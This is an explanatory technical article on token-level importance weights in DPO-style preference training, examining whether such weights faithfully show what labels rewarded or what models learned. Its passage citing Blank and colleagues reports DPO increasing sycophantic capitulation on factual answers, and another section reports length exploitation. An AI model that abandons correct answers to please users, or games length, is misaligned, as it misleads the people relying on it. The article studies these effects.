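# Can Training-Time Importance Weights Explain What an Aligned Model Learned?

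## Preference training, token weights and what an explanation must show

Preference training is a late stage in building a language model. Developers collect pairs of responses, record which one in each pair is better, and adjust the model towards the better ones. Several recent methods give each word of a response its own weight in that adjustment, and the papers that introduce them often present the weights as showing which words the preference depended on.

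A language model assigns probabilities to text, which it handles as tokens (words or pieces of words). As Lambert explains in *An introduction to reinforcement learning from human feedback and post-training* (2026), it predicts the next token from the ones before it and repeats this step to produce a response. The model first learns to do this from a very large body of general text, and developers then refine it. According to *WildTrace* (2026), they typically combine supervised fine-tuning, in which the model imitates good responses; direct preference optimization (DPO), which trains it on pairs of preferred and rejected responses; and reinforcement learning, which makes its high-scoring attempts more likely.

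DPO is less central than it was two years ago. *Frontier Post-Training Recipe Survey* (Lambert and Timbers, 2026) lists DPO in the recipes for Llama 3, Tülu 3 and Olmo 3, but many of the 2026 recipes it describes rely on reinforcement learning and on distillation from specialist models. *What Broke & Why* (2026) reports that developers often skip preference tuning for agents and for reasoning tasks with checkable answers. It remains useful where no program can check the answer. It also needs fewer resources than training on freshly sampled responses and prepares a model well for later reinforcement learning, according to *Exploring the Limits of the Delta Learning Hypothesis* (Curci, Simonazzi et al., 2026).

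### From a preference pair to a loss

Preference training uses preference pairs, each consisting of two responses to the same prompt, one marked chosen and the other rejected. A human annotator or another language model marks each response as a whole, without recording which words led to the choice.

To learn from such marks, developers need an assumption about where they come from. The usual one is the Bradley-Terry model, which dates from 1952. It supposes that every response $y$ to a prompt $x$ has a hidden score, its reward $r(x,y)$, and that the probability of preferring the chosen response $y_w$ to the rejected response $y_l$ is the sigmoid of the difference between their rewards:

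$$P(y_w \succ y_l \mid x) = \sigma\big(r(x,y_w) - r(x,y_l)\big), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}.$$

Equal rewards give a probability of 50%. A one-point lead gives 73%, and a three-point lead gives 95%. Adding the same amount to both rewards does not change the probability.

The older procedure fits a separate reward model to the pairs and then uses reinforcement learning to raise the reward. A penalty on KL divergence, a measure of how far the model's next-token probabilities have moved, keeps it near a frozen copy from before preference training, the reference model. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, found a way to do without the reward model. The best possible solution to the penalised problem has a known form,

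$$\pi(y \mid x) = \frac{1}{Z(x)}\,\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)\, e^{r(x,y)/\beta},$$

where $\pi$ is the trained model, $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ the reference model, $\beta$ the strength of the penalty and $Z(x)$ a constant that makes the probabilities add up to one. Solving for the reward gives $r = \beta \log(\pi/\pi_{\text{ref}}) + \beta \log Z(x)$. The last term depends only on the prompt, so it cancels when one reward is subtracted from the other. What remains contains nothing except the two models' probabilities, and DPO trains on it directly.

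A language model's probability for a response is the product of its probabilities for the tokens, so the logarithm is a sum. Write $\ell_t$ for the log-ratio of token $t$: the log of its probability under the trained model divided by its probability under the reference model, given the prompt and the earlier tokens. The DPO loss for one pair is then

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{DPO}} = -\log \sigma\Big(\beta \sum_{t \in y_w} \ell_t \;-\; \beta \sum_{t \in y_l} \ell_t\Big).$$

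Rafailov, Hejna and colleagues (2024) later derived the same loss token by token in *From r to Q* and interpreted $\beta \ell_t$ as the reward of a single token, though a label on the whole response leaves much about these token rewards undetermined.

### Where a weight enters

Suppose the prompt is "Which city is Australia's capital?", the chosen response is "Canberra is the capital", the rejected response is "Sydney is the capital", and each word counts as one token. Partway through training, the log-ratios might be 0.8, 0.1, 0 and 0.1 for the chosen response, which sum to 1.0, and −0.9, −0.2, −0.1 and −0.3 for the rejected response, which sum to −1.5. With $\beta$ at 0.1, the margin between the responses is 0.25 and the loss is 0.576.

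The next training step raises the log-probability of all four chosen words and lowers that of all four rejected words, each with the same coefficient, here 0.044. The rejected words include "is the capital" after "Sydney", although nothing is wrong with those three words. This problem motivates token weighting. Dutulescu, Ruseti and colleagues (2026) observe in *GAW-PO* that a rejected response is rarely entirely wrong, and that lowering the probability of all of it can suppress correct facts, sound calculations or useful phrasing. *Se-DPO* (2026) similarly argues that one wrong token can flip a preference label, while filler seldom matters to the person judging.

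The remedy is to multiply each log-ratio by an importance weight $w_t$:

$$\mathcal{L}_{w} = -\log \sigma\Big(\beta \sum_{t \in y_w} w_t\,\ell_t \;-\; \beta \sum_{t \in y_l} w_t\,\ell_t\Big).$$

The loss is the same as DPO's when every weight is 1, and the weights act as a mask when the two city names are set to 1 and everything else to 0. With this mask, the margin in the example falls to 0.17, each city name has a coefficient of 0.046, and the other six words have none. Huang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Token-weighted Direct Preference Optimization with Attention*, write the general loss with weights that sum to 1 over a response, then multiply by the response's length to keep the average weight at 1. Dutulescu and colleagues weight only the rejected tokens, whereas Christopoulou, Cardenas and colleagues (2024), in *SparsePO*, put masks on both the log-ratios and a separate KL term for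 every token. The weights may come from attention, gradients or a small network trained alongside the model.

### Three questions a weight might answer

Anyone who sees "Canberra" and "Sydney" highlighted in the pair will probably assume those words are the reason for the preference. The highlighting could be relevant to any of three questions, each of which needs different evidence.

| Question | What the answer describes | How to find out |
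|---|---|---|
| What did the label reward? | The annotators or the judge | Change one feature of a response and see whether the label changes |
| What did the training push on? | The loss and its gradients | Inspect the computation |
| What did the model learn? | The finished model | Test it on new prompts |

Suppose annotators always choose the more accurate response, and accurate responses also tend to be longer. DPO pushes up the probability of every token in the chosen responses, including filler. The model may learn to be accurate, to be long-winded, or some of each, because all of these fit the preference pairs.

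Something close to this happens in practice. In *Disentangling Length from Quality in Direct Preference Optimization*, Park, Ermon and colleagues (2024) trained a 2.8-billion-parameter model on two standard sets of human preferences. In the dialogue set, preferred responses averaged 79.6 tokens and the others 75.7. In the summary set, which annotators had judged for quality and informativeness, the averages were 37.9 and 35.2. Yet the models trained with DPO wrote responses about twice as long on average, well beyond the usual lengths in the data. When the researchers added an explicit length term to the loss, response length returned close to that of the starting model. A mask over those summaries might have correctly marked the informative words in every pair without indicating that the model's responses would double in length.

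Curci and colleagues separate the features developers want a model to learn, such as correctness, from spurious ones, such as length and formatting, and measure how often a single feature would predict the label. In the data they study, a larger model writes every chosen response and a smaller one writes every rejected response, with no annotator judging them. If the larger model uses bullet points in 80% of its responses and the smaller in 30%, bullet points alone predict the label 75% of the time, by their formula of one half plus half the gap. The chosen response was longer in about 82% of pairs from Qwen models and 87% of pairs from Gemma models, compared with 55% in a dataset that used many models and a judge. Pairs from OLMo 2 models showed no such tendency for the chosen response to be longer, but formatting still distinguished chosen from rejected responses in one of those sets. On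 school maths problems, a simple classifier that used only style features separated the two with a score of 0.83, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect.

Length is an awkward example because a longer response may really be more informative, as Singhal, Xu and colleagues acknowledge in *A Long Way to Go* (2023). They also found that reinforcement learning with a reward based on length alone did nearly as well as with a learned reward. On a question-answering dataset, simulated judges preferred the length-only model's responses to the starting model's 56% of the time, compared with 58% for the model trained with the learned reward. *One Bias After Another* (2026) addresses the ambiguity by padding correct answers to maths questions while keeping them correct, so any change in a reward model's score has to come from the wording and length.

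Models can also learn something other than what the preference labels mark when length plays no part. In *Decomposing the Delta*, Lee, Zhou and colleagues (2026) trained one model on four versions of a maths preference set, covering every combination of correct and incorrect responses as chosen and rejected. Accuracy rose from about 71.1% to between 71.9% and 73.0% in all four, including the version that marked wrong answers as chosen over right ones. The conventional labelling, with correct answers chosen over incorrect ones, did best, so correctness contributed to the gain, but most of it came from other factors.

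Blank, Ying and colleagues (2026) report a more worrying case in *Sycophantic Agreement Transfers with Neutral Data via Contrastive Preference Optimization*. They measured how often a model that has answered a factual question correctly gives up its answer when the user objects. For OLMo-3-7B, the rate rose from 12% to 32% after DPO. The preference data held no overt example of this behaviour. Only 11 pairs contained a factual correction by the user, and in those the user typically asked for an update to something the model had missed. Yet when the model was trained on the part of the data in which one larger model wrote all the chosen responses and one smaller model wrote all the rejected ones, the rate was 35%, compared with 0.6% when it was trained with the chosen and rejected labels swapped. Blank and colleagues conclude that the signal is spread thinly over the whole dataset, which would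 mean that no word in any one pair is the right one to highlight.

### Faithful and plausible explanations

An explanation of a model's output can convince people and still be wrong. Jacovi and Goldberg (2020), in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, distinguish plausible explanations, which people find convincing, from faithful ones, which accurately reflect how the model reached its output. They imagine a system that highlights random content words when the model is right and random punctuation when it is wrong. Its users would make better decisions because highlighted punctuation would lead them to distrust wrong answers, even though the highlighting would have nothing to do with how the model works.

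Jacovi and Goldberg conclude that human judgement cannot test faithfulness. People who need an explanation don't already know how the model reasoned, so they approve explanations that match their own idea of how it should reason. "Canberra" looks like the right word to highlight to anyone who knows the capital of Australia, whether or not the model relied on it, so looking right is weak evidence of faithfulness. They also want faithfulness treated as a matter of degree, because any explanation simplifies and a determined critic can always find an input on which it fails.

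They were writing about single predictions by a finished model. Preference training involves more than one process that an explanation could be faithful to. A weight can describe a training step exactly but misdescribe both the annotator's reasons and the resulting model.

It also matters when an explanation is produced. Importance weights are part of training, while a post-hoc tool is applied to a finished model or dataset. Rafailov and colleagues used a post-hoc tool in their 2024 paper. They took a correct summary of a post about a job offer, changed the salary from 38,000 to 250,000 and the entry-level position to a management one, and coloured each token by its log-ratio under a model already trained with DPO. The altered words stood out. The log-ratio also appears in the DPO loss, but here it was measured after training, and Rafailov and colleagues presented the result as an early,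 qualitative sign.

### The case for training-time weights

Anyone using a post-hoc tool must choose what to delete, what to compare against or which approximation to trust, and two reasonable choices can give different pictures. Reading a training-time weight requires none of these choices, because the weight is a number in the loss. It multiplies its token's log-ratio and therefore the direct push on that token's probability. A developer can save the weights for every pair in the dataset and recompute each token's term exactly. If the weight on a log-ratio is 0, that term contributed nothing, and no further experiment is needed to establish this. Jacovi and Goldberg warn that "inherently interpretable" is only a claim until someone verifies it. A reader can verify a weight's role in the loss from the equation itself.

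Performance also supports the case. Christopoulou and colleagues start from the observation that human preference "is often dependent on specific words or phrases", and they report that their masks give "meaningful weights" to tokens. Dutulescu and colleagues report an average gain of 0.97 points over DPO on 11 benchmarks. It is reasonable, though not conclusive, to infer that the weights fell on the right tokens, since the models would not be expected to improve otherwise. The formula Dutulescu and colleagues use keeps every weight between about 0.27 and 0.73, so each rejected token gets a lighter penalty than under DPO, and a lighter penalty might help however the weights are distributed among the tokens. Distinguishing the two explanations requires a comparison run that assigns the same weights to different tokens.

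The certainty about the loss does not extend to the choice of weights either. Huang and colleagues derive their weighted objective without assuming anything about where the weights come from, so the derivation would hold even for random weights. They present attention as one option among many. The finished model also writes its responses without the weights. Christopoulou and colleagues, for example, apply their masks only during training.

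## How each method computes its token weights

The weighted loss accepts any weights, so a weight's meaning depends on how it is computed. The main methods derive weights from quite different sources, including word counts, activations, gradients, attention and comparisons between two models.

For any of these methods, swapping the chosen and rejected labels in a preference pair and recomputing the weights shows whether the weights depend on the label. If they stay the same, they reflect some other property of the text or the model. The label still determines, in the loss, which response's tokens training pushes up in probability and which it pushes down. But the weights can match what the annotators rewarded only to the extent that the other property correlates with the annotators' reasons.

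### Word frequency

Anisotropic DPO has the simplest weights. Saini, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *Masking Frequent Tokens Sharpens Direct Preference Optimization*, count how often each token type occurs in the first 4,000 training pairs, pooling the chosen and rejected responses. If $f(v)$ is the share of response tokens that belong to type $v$, the weight is

$$w(v) = \begin{cases} 0 & \text{if } f(v) > 0.002, \\ 1 & \text{otherwise.} \end{cases}$$

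Every occurrence of a word therefore has the same weight, regardless of the prompt or which response contains it, and the weights stay fixed throughout training. A masked word has no term of its own in the loss, but the model still uses it as context when predicting later words.

One version of the mask covers 50 token types, including "the", "is", "and", "or", the comma, line breaks and the asterisks of Markdown formatting. In the pair about Australia's capital, it would remove "is" and "the" and keep "Canberra", "Sydney" and "capital". It would do the same if an annotator had mistakenly marked the Sydney answer as better. Saini and colleagues designed the mask to work this way and describe it as label-agnostic.

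They expect it to help because frequent tokens appear in both responses of a pair. In a dialogue dataset from Anthropic, 69 token types make up 55.1% of all response tokens and 85.9% of the tokens shared by both responses. Saini and colleagues also tested how well these frequent tokens predict the human labels. PairRM, a reward model that compares two responses, agreed with the labels 67.8% of the time on the full responses. Agreement was 61.4% without the frequent tokens and 56.7% without an equal number of randomly selected ones. With the frequent tokens alone, it was 51.7%, close to chance.

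On average, the masked words carry little of the information that PairRM uses to predict a preference. However, Saini and colleagues acknowledge that deleting half the words also makes a response shorter and less coherent, and the test can't show that the mask suits any given pair. Two answers to a legal question may differ mainly in "and" and "or", which the mask removes. Annotators may also like bold headings, in which case the asterisks influenced the label, but the mask removes them too.

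### Activations of the reference model

Christopoulou and colleagues derive their masks from the reference model in two ways. The simpler variant, MaPO, uses activations, the numbers that a network's internal units produce as it processes a token. They collect activations from the attention layers, feed-forward layers and residual connections throughout the model. At each of these sites $g$, they average the activations for token $t$ into a single number $\bar a_g^t$, standardise it over the response, and then average over all sites:

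$$\tilde a_g^t = \frac{\bar a_g^t - \operatorname{mean}(\bar a_g)}{\operatorname{std}(\bar a_g)}, \qquad m_t = \operatorname{mean}_g\big(\tilde a_g^t\big).$$

A token gets a high weight if the reference model's activations are higher at that token than elsewhere in the same response. The computation uses no label and does not compare the two responses.

MaPO's standardised scores add up to zero over a response, so unless all the weights are zero, some must be negative. A negative weight reverses the direct push on a token, so training would lower the probability of some words in the chosen response. Christopoulou and colleagues define their masks as lying between 0 and 1, but MaPO's formula has no step that brings the scores into that range. Without knowing how an implementation treats negative values, we can't tell whether a low MaPO weight means that training ignored a word or pushed its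 probability the wrong way.

### Saliency and position

Yang, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *Token-Importance Guided Direct Preference Optimization*, use gradients. Their method, TI-DPO, begins with the response's embeddings, the vectors that represent its tokens at the model's input. The model processes the response and, at the last step, gives every token in its vocabulary a logit, a raw score that it would normally convert into a probability. Yang and colleagues select the largest of these logits and compute how strongly it would respond to a small change in each embedding:

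$$I_t = \big\lVert \nabla_{e_t} \max_v L_{T-1}(v) \big\rVert_1.$$

Here $e_t$ is the embedding of token $t$, $L_{T-1}(v)$ is the logit of vocabulary item $v$ at the last step, and the bars stand for the sum of the absolute values of the gradient's components.

This method measures saliency for a next-token prediction. In "Canberra is the capital", the last step predicts the final word from the three before it. "Canberra" scores highly if changing it would strongly affect the logit of the model's top guess. The score doesn't directly depend on whether "Canberra" correctly answers the question or on the annotator's choice. Yang and colleagues call a token critical when it has a significant effect on the reward, but the quantity they differentiate doesn't include the reward. The score also has no sign, so a word that raises the top logit receives the same score as one that lowers it by the same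 amount.

Yang and colleagues regard raw gradients as noisy, so they add a bell-shaped prior that depends only on a token's position. They cite evidence that language models neglect the middle of long inputs, and the prior is meant to compensate for this. For a response of length $T$, with positions counted from 0, the prior and the final weight are

$$P_t = \exp\!\left(-\frac{1}{2}\left(\frac{t-(T-1)/2}{T/4}\right)^{2}\right), \qquad w_t = \lambda\,\frac{I_t}{\sum_j I_j} + (1-\lambda)\,P_t .$$

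The gradient scores sum to 1 over the response, but the prior as written does not. Yang and colleagues call its values unnormalised and show no later step that normalises them, although they describe the result as a mixture of two distributions. For a 200-token response, the prior sums to about 120. With $\lambda$ at 0.5, the gradients would then supply less than 1% of the total weight, and the weights would form almost the same bell curve for every response of that length. If the implementation divides the prior by its sum before mixing, each part supplies half the total weight.

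In the short example, suppose "Canberra" has 70% of the gradient score and the other three words have 10% each. For four tokens, the prior is 0.32 for the first and last words and 0.88 for the two in the middle. With $\lambda$ at 0.5 and no normalisation, "Canberra" has a weight of 0.51, and "is" and "the" have 0.49 each. With normalisation, the weights are 0.42 for "Canberra" and 0.23 each for "is" and "the". In both versions, the prior is higher for "is" and "the" than for "Canberra", the only word that answers the question, because "Canberra" comes first.

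The weights that Yang and colleagues publish for a medical answer don't show which version they used. The word "that", near the middle of the sentence, has a weight of 0.02, but the unnormalised prior would give it a far higher weight for any $\lambda$ in their recommended range of 0.3 to 0.7. Four other words have weights of 0.85 or more, which is impossible if the weights add up to 1. They must have scaled these weights in some other way.

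TI-DPO has a second loss term that does not use the token weights. During training, the model generates a new response, and this term penalises the model unless that response's log-ratios are closer to those of the chosen response than to those of the rejected one. Even a complete record of the token weights would therefore leave out part of the training signal.

Yang and colleagues compute the weights for each response separately and in the same way, whether it was preferred or rejected, so swapping the labels of a pair doesn't change its weights. The annotators' choices can affect the weights only indirectly. The algorithm recomputes the scores for every batch, and if it uses the model under training, labels from earlier batches will have changed that model. A bias in the annotations would therefore have to alter the model's next-token predictions before it could show up in the weights.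 This gives little support to the paper's suggestion that if a model reinforces a bias, the token weights "make the source of the bias explicit and detectable".

### Attention while judging

AttentionPO's weights are more closely related to the preference itself, because Huang and colleagues take them from a model that is comparing the two responses. They show the reference model both responses, without the preference label, and ask it to say which is better with a single token, "A" or "B". They then record how much attention this verdict token gives to each response token in the model's last layer, averaged over the attention heads (parallel units that each compute their own attention weights). To offset any bias towards the response shown first, they repeat this with the order reversed and average the two results.

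If $a_t$ is this average for token $t$ of a response $y$ with $|y|$ tokens, the basic weight is

$$w_t = |y|\,\frac{a_t}{\sum_j a_j}.$$

Huang and colleagues also correct the first token's weight, because language models tend to give a lot of attention to the first token of a text regardless of what it is. In one of the two models they tested, the first response token received 12.55% of the attention, compared with 3.35% for the second and 2.55% for the third. They looked through their data and found that opening words usually matter little, so in any response of at least five tokens they set the first token's weight to the average and rescale the others. In "Canberra is the capital of Australia", this would set the weight of "Canberra" to 1 (if it counts as one token), however much attention it received. The rule is sensible for responses that open with "Sure" or "Here is", but it also overrides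 the attention-based weight when a response opens with the answer.

Swapping the labels changes nothing here either, because the model never receives the labels and the procedure averages over both orders. The procedure doesn't compare the model's verdict with the label, so the model's attention supplies the weights even if it prefers the rejected response.

The judge and the labeller are also different systems. The attention came from 8-billion-parameter versions of Llama 3, while the labels came from GPT-4's grades for instruction-following, helpfulness, honesty and truthfulness in one experiment and from PairRM's scores in the other. At best, the weights show what a Llama model attends to when it judges a pair, and this matches the reasons behind the label only if the model uses the same criteria as GPT-4 or PairRM.

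### A mask trained along with the model

In SparsePO, the other variant by Christopoulou and colleagues, the mask comes from a small network that they train together with the language model. Its input is the reference model's hidden states, the vectors that represent a token in its context at each layer. For token $t$, with hidden state $h_t^{(l)}$ at layer $l$, the network computes

$$m_t^{(l)} = \mathrm{ReLU}\big(h_t^{(l)}\cdot v^{(l)} + b^{(l)}\big), \qquad m_t = \mathrm{ReLU}\Big(\sum_l o_l\, m_t^{(l)}\Big),$$

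where $v^{(l)}$, $b^{(l)}$ and $o_l$ are learned parameters. ReLU replaces negative numbers with 0 and leaves positive ones unchanged. This is why many mask values are exactly 0. It sets no upper limit, so a value can exceed 1 even though Christopoulou and colleagues define the mask as lying between 0 and 1.

The network doesn't receive the label, and the same network serves both responses. Christopoulou and colleagues first tried separate ones for chosen and rejected responses but found that they overfitted. The label can reach the mask only through the loss. In the version with one mask for both the log-ratios and the KL terms, the loss is

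$$-\log\sigma\Big(\beta\sum_{t\in y_w} m_t(\ell_t - k_t) - \beta\sum_{t\in y_l} m_t(\ell_t - k_t)\Big),$$

with $\ell_t$ for the log-ratio, as before, and $k_t$ for the KL divergence at token $t$.

Differentiating with respect to $m_t$ shows how training changes the mask. On a chosen token, training pushes the mask value up if $\ell_t$ is greater than $k_t$ and down if it is smaller. On a rejected token, it does the opposite. Early in training, when the KL terms are small, the mask therefore tends to grow on chosen tokens that the model has already made more likely and on rejected tokens that it has already made less likely. If we use the log-ratios from the Australian example, set all masks to 1 and leave out the KL terms, the upward push is 0.035 for "Canberra", 0.039 for "Sydney" and at most 0.013 for every other word.

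A large mask value can thus mean that the model has already moved a word's probability in the direction of the label. If training has instead accidentally made a rejected word more likely, the loss lowers the mask on that word. This is more troubling for using the mask as an explanation, because the mask may leave out exactly the words on which the model is learning the wrong thing.

For the swap check, suppose every label in the dataset had been reversed from the start. Early in training, the log-ratios would have moved by about the same amounts in the opposite direction. The mask's update depends on the label and the log-ratio together, so the two reversals would cancel and the mask would grow on roughly the same words. SparsePO's mask needs labels to develop, but at this stage it hardly depends on which response has which label.

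The mask also changes during training. In experiments on film reviews, Christopoulou and colleagues found that about 80% of the log-ratio mask on chosen responses was zero at the start, but with some settings only 20% was zero at the end. A heatmap of the same review could therefore highlight a few words or most of the text, depending on when someone saved the mask.

### A ratio between two models, and two senses of "importance"

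TIS-DPO takes its weights from a pair of contrasting models, one inclined towards good responses and one inclined towards bad ones. Let $p^+_t$ be the probability that the good model gives to token $t$, given the prompt and the earlier tokens, and $p^-_t$ the probability that the bad model gives to it. The weight of the token is

$$w_t = k\,e^{\mu c_t}, \qquad c_t = \mathrm{clamp}\big(\log p^+_t - \log p^-_t,\; L,\; U\big).$$

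The clamp prevents extreme weights by replacing values below $L$ with $L$ and values above $U$ with $U$. The constant $k$ sets the overall scale, and $\mu$ is positive for chosen tokens and negative for rejected ones. Tokens more probable under the good model therefore get more weight in chosen responses, while those more probable under the bad model get more weight in rejected ones. For example, if the good model gives "Canberra" a probability of 0.6 and the bad model gives it 0.3, its weight is 2 when $k$ and $\mu$ are both 1 and the clamp has no effect.

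Developers can build the two models in three ways. They can give one model two opposite prompts, such as one for harmless answers and one for harmful ones. They can fine-tune one copy on the chosen responses and another on the rejected ones. Or they can train one copy with DPO normally and another with the labels reversed. The label shapes the ratio in the two methods that involve training. In the prompting method, the ratio depends on the wording of the prompts, and the label determines only the sign of $\mu$.

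Of these methods, TIS-DPO with trained models is the most closely connected to the labels, since its ratio compares a model trained on the chosen responses with one trained on the rejected responses. But the ratio also reflects any other difference between the two groups, such as the use of bullet points, whether or not annotators cared about it. Yang and colleagues raise a different objection, that the weights become unreliable when the two models' outputs are inconsistent.

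The "IS" in the name stands for importance sampling, a statistical technique that reweights a sample to match the population of interest. Suppose half of a country's people live in cities, but 80% of survey respondents do. A pollster can correct for this by giving each city resident a weight of 0.5/0.8, or 0.625, and everyone else a weight of 0.5/0.2, or 2.5. Each weight is a density ratio, the frequency of a group in the population divided by its frequency in the sample. "Importance" refers to this ratio. Rural residents get the larger weight because the sample has too few of them, not because their opinions matter more.

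In TIS-DPO, the population of interest is an ideal dataset in which all tokens of a chosen response have the same expected reward, as do all tokens of a rejected one. The weights are meant to correct for the difference between the real data and this ideal. Because the ideal dataset isn't available, the method estimates the weights from the ratio between the two models. Most other methods use "importance" in their names and descriptions to mean relevance, so an important token is supposed to be one that mattered to the preference or to the model. The two meanings are easy to confuse in TIS-DPO because the correction depends on the token's estimated reward. A heatmap of its weights shows relevance only if the two models' ratio is a good estimate of the reward, though it looks like a map of relevance either way.

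### Gradients compared with the chosen response

Dutulescu and colleagues' method, GAW-PO, takes gradients with respect to the model's parameters, which TI-DPO does not. Each gradient therefore describes how the model would have to change to make a certain token more likely. GAW-PO also uses its gradients for a narrower purpose than TI-DPO does. For each token in the rejected response, it estimates whether penalising that token would undo something the model should learn from the chosen responses.

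Separate gradients for all the parameters of a large model would be too expensive, so Dutulescu and colleagues attach an adapter, a small set of extra parameters, and compute the gradients only for that. For each rejected token they obtain a gradient $g_t$. For each chosen response they add up the gradients of its tokens, scaled so that a few surprising words don't dominate the sum. This gives a direction $g_{\text{pair}}$ for the pair and, averaged over all pairs, a direction $g_{\text{all}}$ for the dataset. The weight is

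$$s_t = \max\big(g_t\cdot g_{\text{pair}},\; g_t\cdot g_{\text{all}}\big), \qquad w_t = \sigma\!\left(-\frac{s_t}{\max_j |s_j|}\right).$$

A rejected token gets a lighter penalty if the dot product is positive, because making that token more likely would also help the chosen responses. If the dot product is negative, the two conflict and the penalty stays heavier. "Sydney" and "Canberra" compete for the same position after the same prompt, so making one more likely tends to make the other less likely, and their gradients should conflict. The words "is the capital" occur in both responses, and their gradients should largely agree. If the scores for "Sydney is the capital" were −4, 1, 2 and 3, the weights would be 0.73, 0.44, 0.38 and 0.32.

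Dividing by the largest score makes each token's weight relative to the other tokens in the same response. If a rejected response's scores aren't all zero, at least one of its tokens has a weight of either 0.27 or 0.73, even if all of its tokens barely interact with the chosen responses. A weight of 0.73 can therefore reflect very different amounts of conflict in different responses. Dutulescu and colleagues compute the weights once, before the main training begins, so the weights describe the starting model, not the one DPO produces.

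The label affects the weights because it determines which response supplies the reference direction and which one receives the weights. A token's weight measures how much it interferes with the chosen responses, not how responsible it is for the rejection. For example, a rude phrase could be the whole reason an annotator rejected a response. If the phrase's gradient is nearly unrelated to the chosen responses, its score will still be close to zero and its weight about 0.5, in the middle of the range.

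### Probability ranks at matching positions

Zhu, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *PORT*, address a different problem. Some preference labels are wrong, and they want to limit the damage. Their analysis leads to an ideal weight proportional to

$$\exp\big(-\lambda\,\eta\,\lVert\nabla\delta_t\rVert\big),$$

where $\eta$ is the probability that the label is wrong, $\delta_t$ is the difference between the chosen and rejected log-ratios at position $t$, and $\lambda$ controls the strength of the effect. A position should count for less if the label is doubtful and the position would have a large effect on the model. Like TIS-DPO's weight, this one is a density ratio in the analysis. It turns the distribution of the real data into a reweighted one, and Zhu and colleagues require it to average 1.

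Nobody knows the error probabilities, and the gradients are expensive, so they replace both with a quantity that is easy to compute. They pool the probabilities that the current model gives to all the tokens in a batch and find each token's percentile rank. With $F^+_t$ for the rank of the chosen token at position $t$ and $F^-_t$ for that of the rejected token, the weight in practice is

$$w_t = 1.5\,\exp\big(-0.3\,(F^-_t - F^+_t)\big).$$

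The paper's overview diagram omits the minus sign, but only the version with the minus sign fits the stated aim of suppressing doubtful tokens. Ranks lie between 0 and 1, so the weights lie between about 1.11 and 2.02. Because every weight exceeds 1, even a position that PORT "suppresses" gets a stronger direct push than it would from an unweighted loss at the same margin.

The gap between the ranks only loosely tracks the gradient measure it stands in for. In a check on 8,752 tokens, the two had a correlation of 0.45, so the gap accounts for about a fifth of the variance in the gradient measure. Zhu and colleagues also assume in their analysis that swapping the labels of the two responses leaves a weight unchanged. For the weight they use in practice, the swap reverses the gap, so a weight of 2.02 becomes 1.11.

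PORT gives the chosen and rejected tokens at the same position a single shared weight. This works well for "Canberra is the capital" and "Sydney is the capital". In Zhu and colleagues' own, longer version of this example, the chosen response follows "Canberra" with "which was purpose-built" and the rejected one follows "Sydney" with "as it is the largest city". "Which" then shares a weight with "as", and "was" with "it". Comparing these words shows only that some are more predictable than others.

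At the city names, the method assigns a lower weight when the model disagrees with the label, because it treats disagreement as a sign that the label may be wrong. If the model still considers "Sydney" more likely than "Canberra", with ranks of 0.9 and 0.6, the weight is 1.37. If the ranks are reversed, it is 1.64. Lowering the weight may be a good policy for noisy data, but it also means that a correct label counts for less where the model most needs correcting, which is almost the opposite of what a reader of a heatmap might assume.

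### Where the label enters

| Method | What the number measures | Does the preference label enter the weight? |
|---|---|---|
| Anisotropic DPO | Whether the token type is rare enough in the training responses | No |
| MaPO | How high the reference model's activations are, compared with the rest of the response | No |
| TI-DPO | How sensitive the top logit at the last step is to the token, mixed with closeness to the middle | Not directly; earlier labels may have changed the model |
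| AttentionPO | How much attention the reference model gives the token when judging the pair | No; the judging prompt hides it |
| SparsePO | The output of a network trained to reduce the preference loss | Only through the loss |
| TIS-DPO | How much likelier the token is under a "good" model than under a "bad" one | Yes with trained models; with prompting, only in the sign of the exponent |
| GAW-PO | Whether penalising a rejected token would work against the chosen responses | Yes; it determines which response is the reference |
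| PORT | How the model ranks the chosen token against the rejected one at the same position | Yes; it sets the sign of the gap |

Christopoulou and colleagues' SePO first trains a model with DPO, uses that model's token rewards to select tokens, and then trains again with the weights of all other tokens set to zero. Its weights depend on the labels through the first round of training. Dutulescu and colleagues' AAO gives a token a low weight if a similar one occurs in the other response. AAO compares input embeddings, which ignore context, so it can treat a wrong number in a calculation as shared content merely because the same digit appears somewhere in the correct answer.

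According to Huang and colleagues, D²PO gives earlier tokens more weight by a fixed rule. TI-DPO's prior favours the middle, and AttentionPO overrides the value it measures at the first token. These rules are assumptions about responses in general. None of them comes from the annotators, and they can't all describe where annotators find their reasons. The developers may have good grounds for them, but a word in the middle of a response may be highlighted because of the method's rule rather than the annotators' preference.

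Some of the methods use the label, but it records only which of two responses someone preferred. Suppose one annotator knows the capital of Australia and chooses the Canberra answer because it is correct, while another doesn't know and chooses it by tossing a coin. If the rest of the dataset is unchanged, GAW-PO assigns the same weights to the pair in both cases.

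## What a preference label settles about individual tokens

Careless annotators and confounded datasets make it hard to tell what a label rewarded, but part of the difficulty would remain without them. Even if every annotator were thoughtful, labels were unlimited, and people chose between responses exactly as the Bradley-Terry model assumes, the labels would determine only how much better one whole response is than another, not which words make it better.

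### One constraint on a sum

In their 2024 paper, Rafailov and colleagues give every token $t$ a reward $r_t$ and let the preference depend on the totals:

$$P(y_w \succ y_l \mid x) = \sigma\Big(\sum_{t\in y_w} r_t - \sum_{t\in y_l} r_t\Big).$$

If the tokens of a three-token response have rewards of 0, 0 and 2, annotators prefer it with probability $\sigma(2)$, or 0.881, to a response whose rewards total 0. Rewards of 1, 1 and 0 give the same probability, as do 3, −2 and 1, because each set totals 2. The last token accounts for the whole preference in the first case and contributes nothing in the second. In the third, the middle token is a flaw that the other two outweigh. Each case should have a different heatmap, but no number of labels on this pair could favour one of them.

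A 200-token response has 200 unknown token rewards, but comparing it with a response of known value gives only one equation. *Towards Bridging the Reward-Generation Gap in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2025) notes that the usual Bradley-Terry model doesn't cover preferences between partial responses.

Even with importance weights, a preference label doesn't determine each token's log-ratio. It constrains only a weighted sum of them, and a model can fit the label under very different weights. If a developer masks every word in "Canberra is the capital" and "Sydney is the capital" except "capital", the model can fit the label by making "capital" much less likely after "Sydney is the" than after "Canberra is the". A mask that keeps only the city names can reach an equally low loss on this pair, so the low loss isn't evidence for either mask.

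### Potential-based shaping

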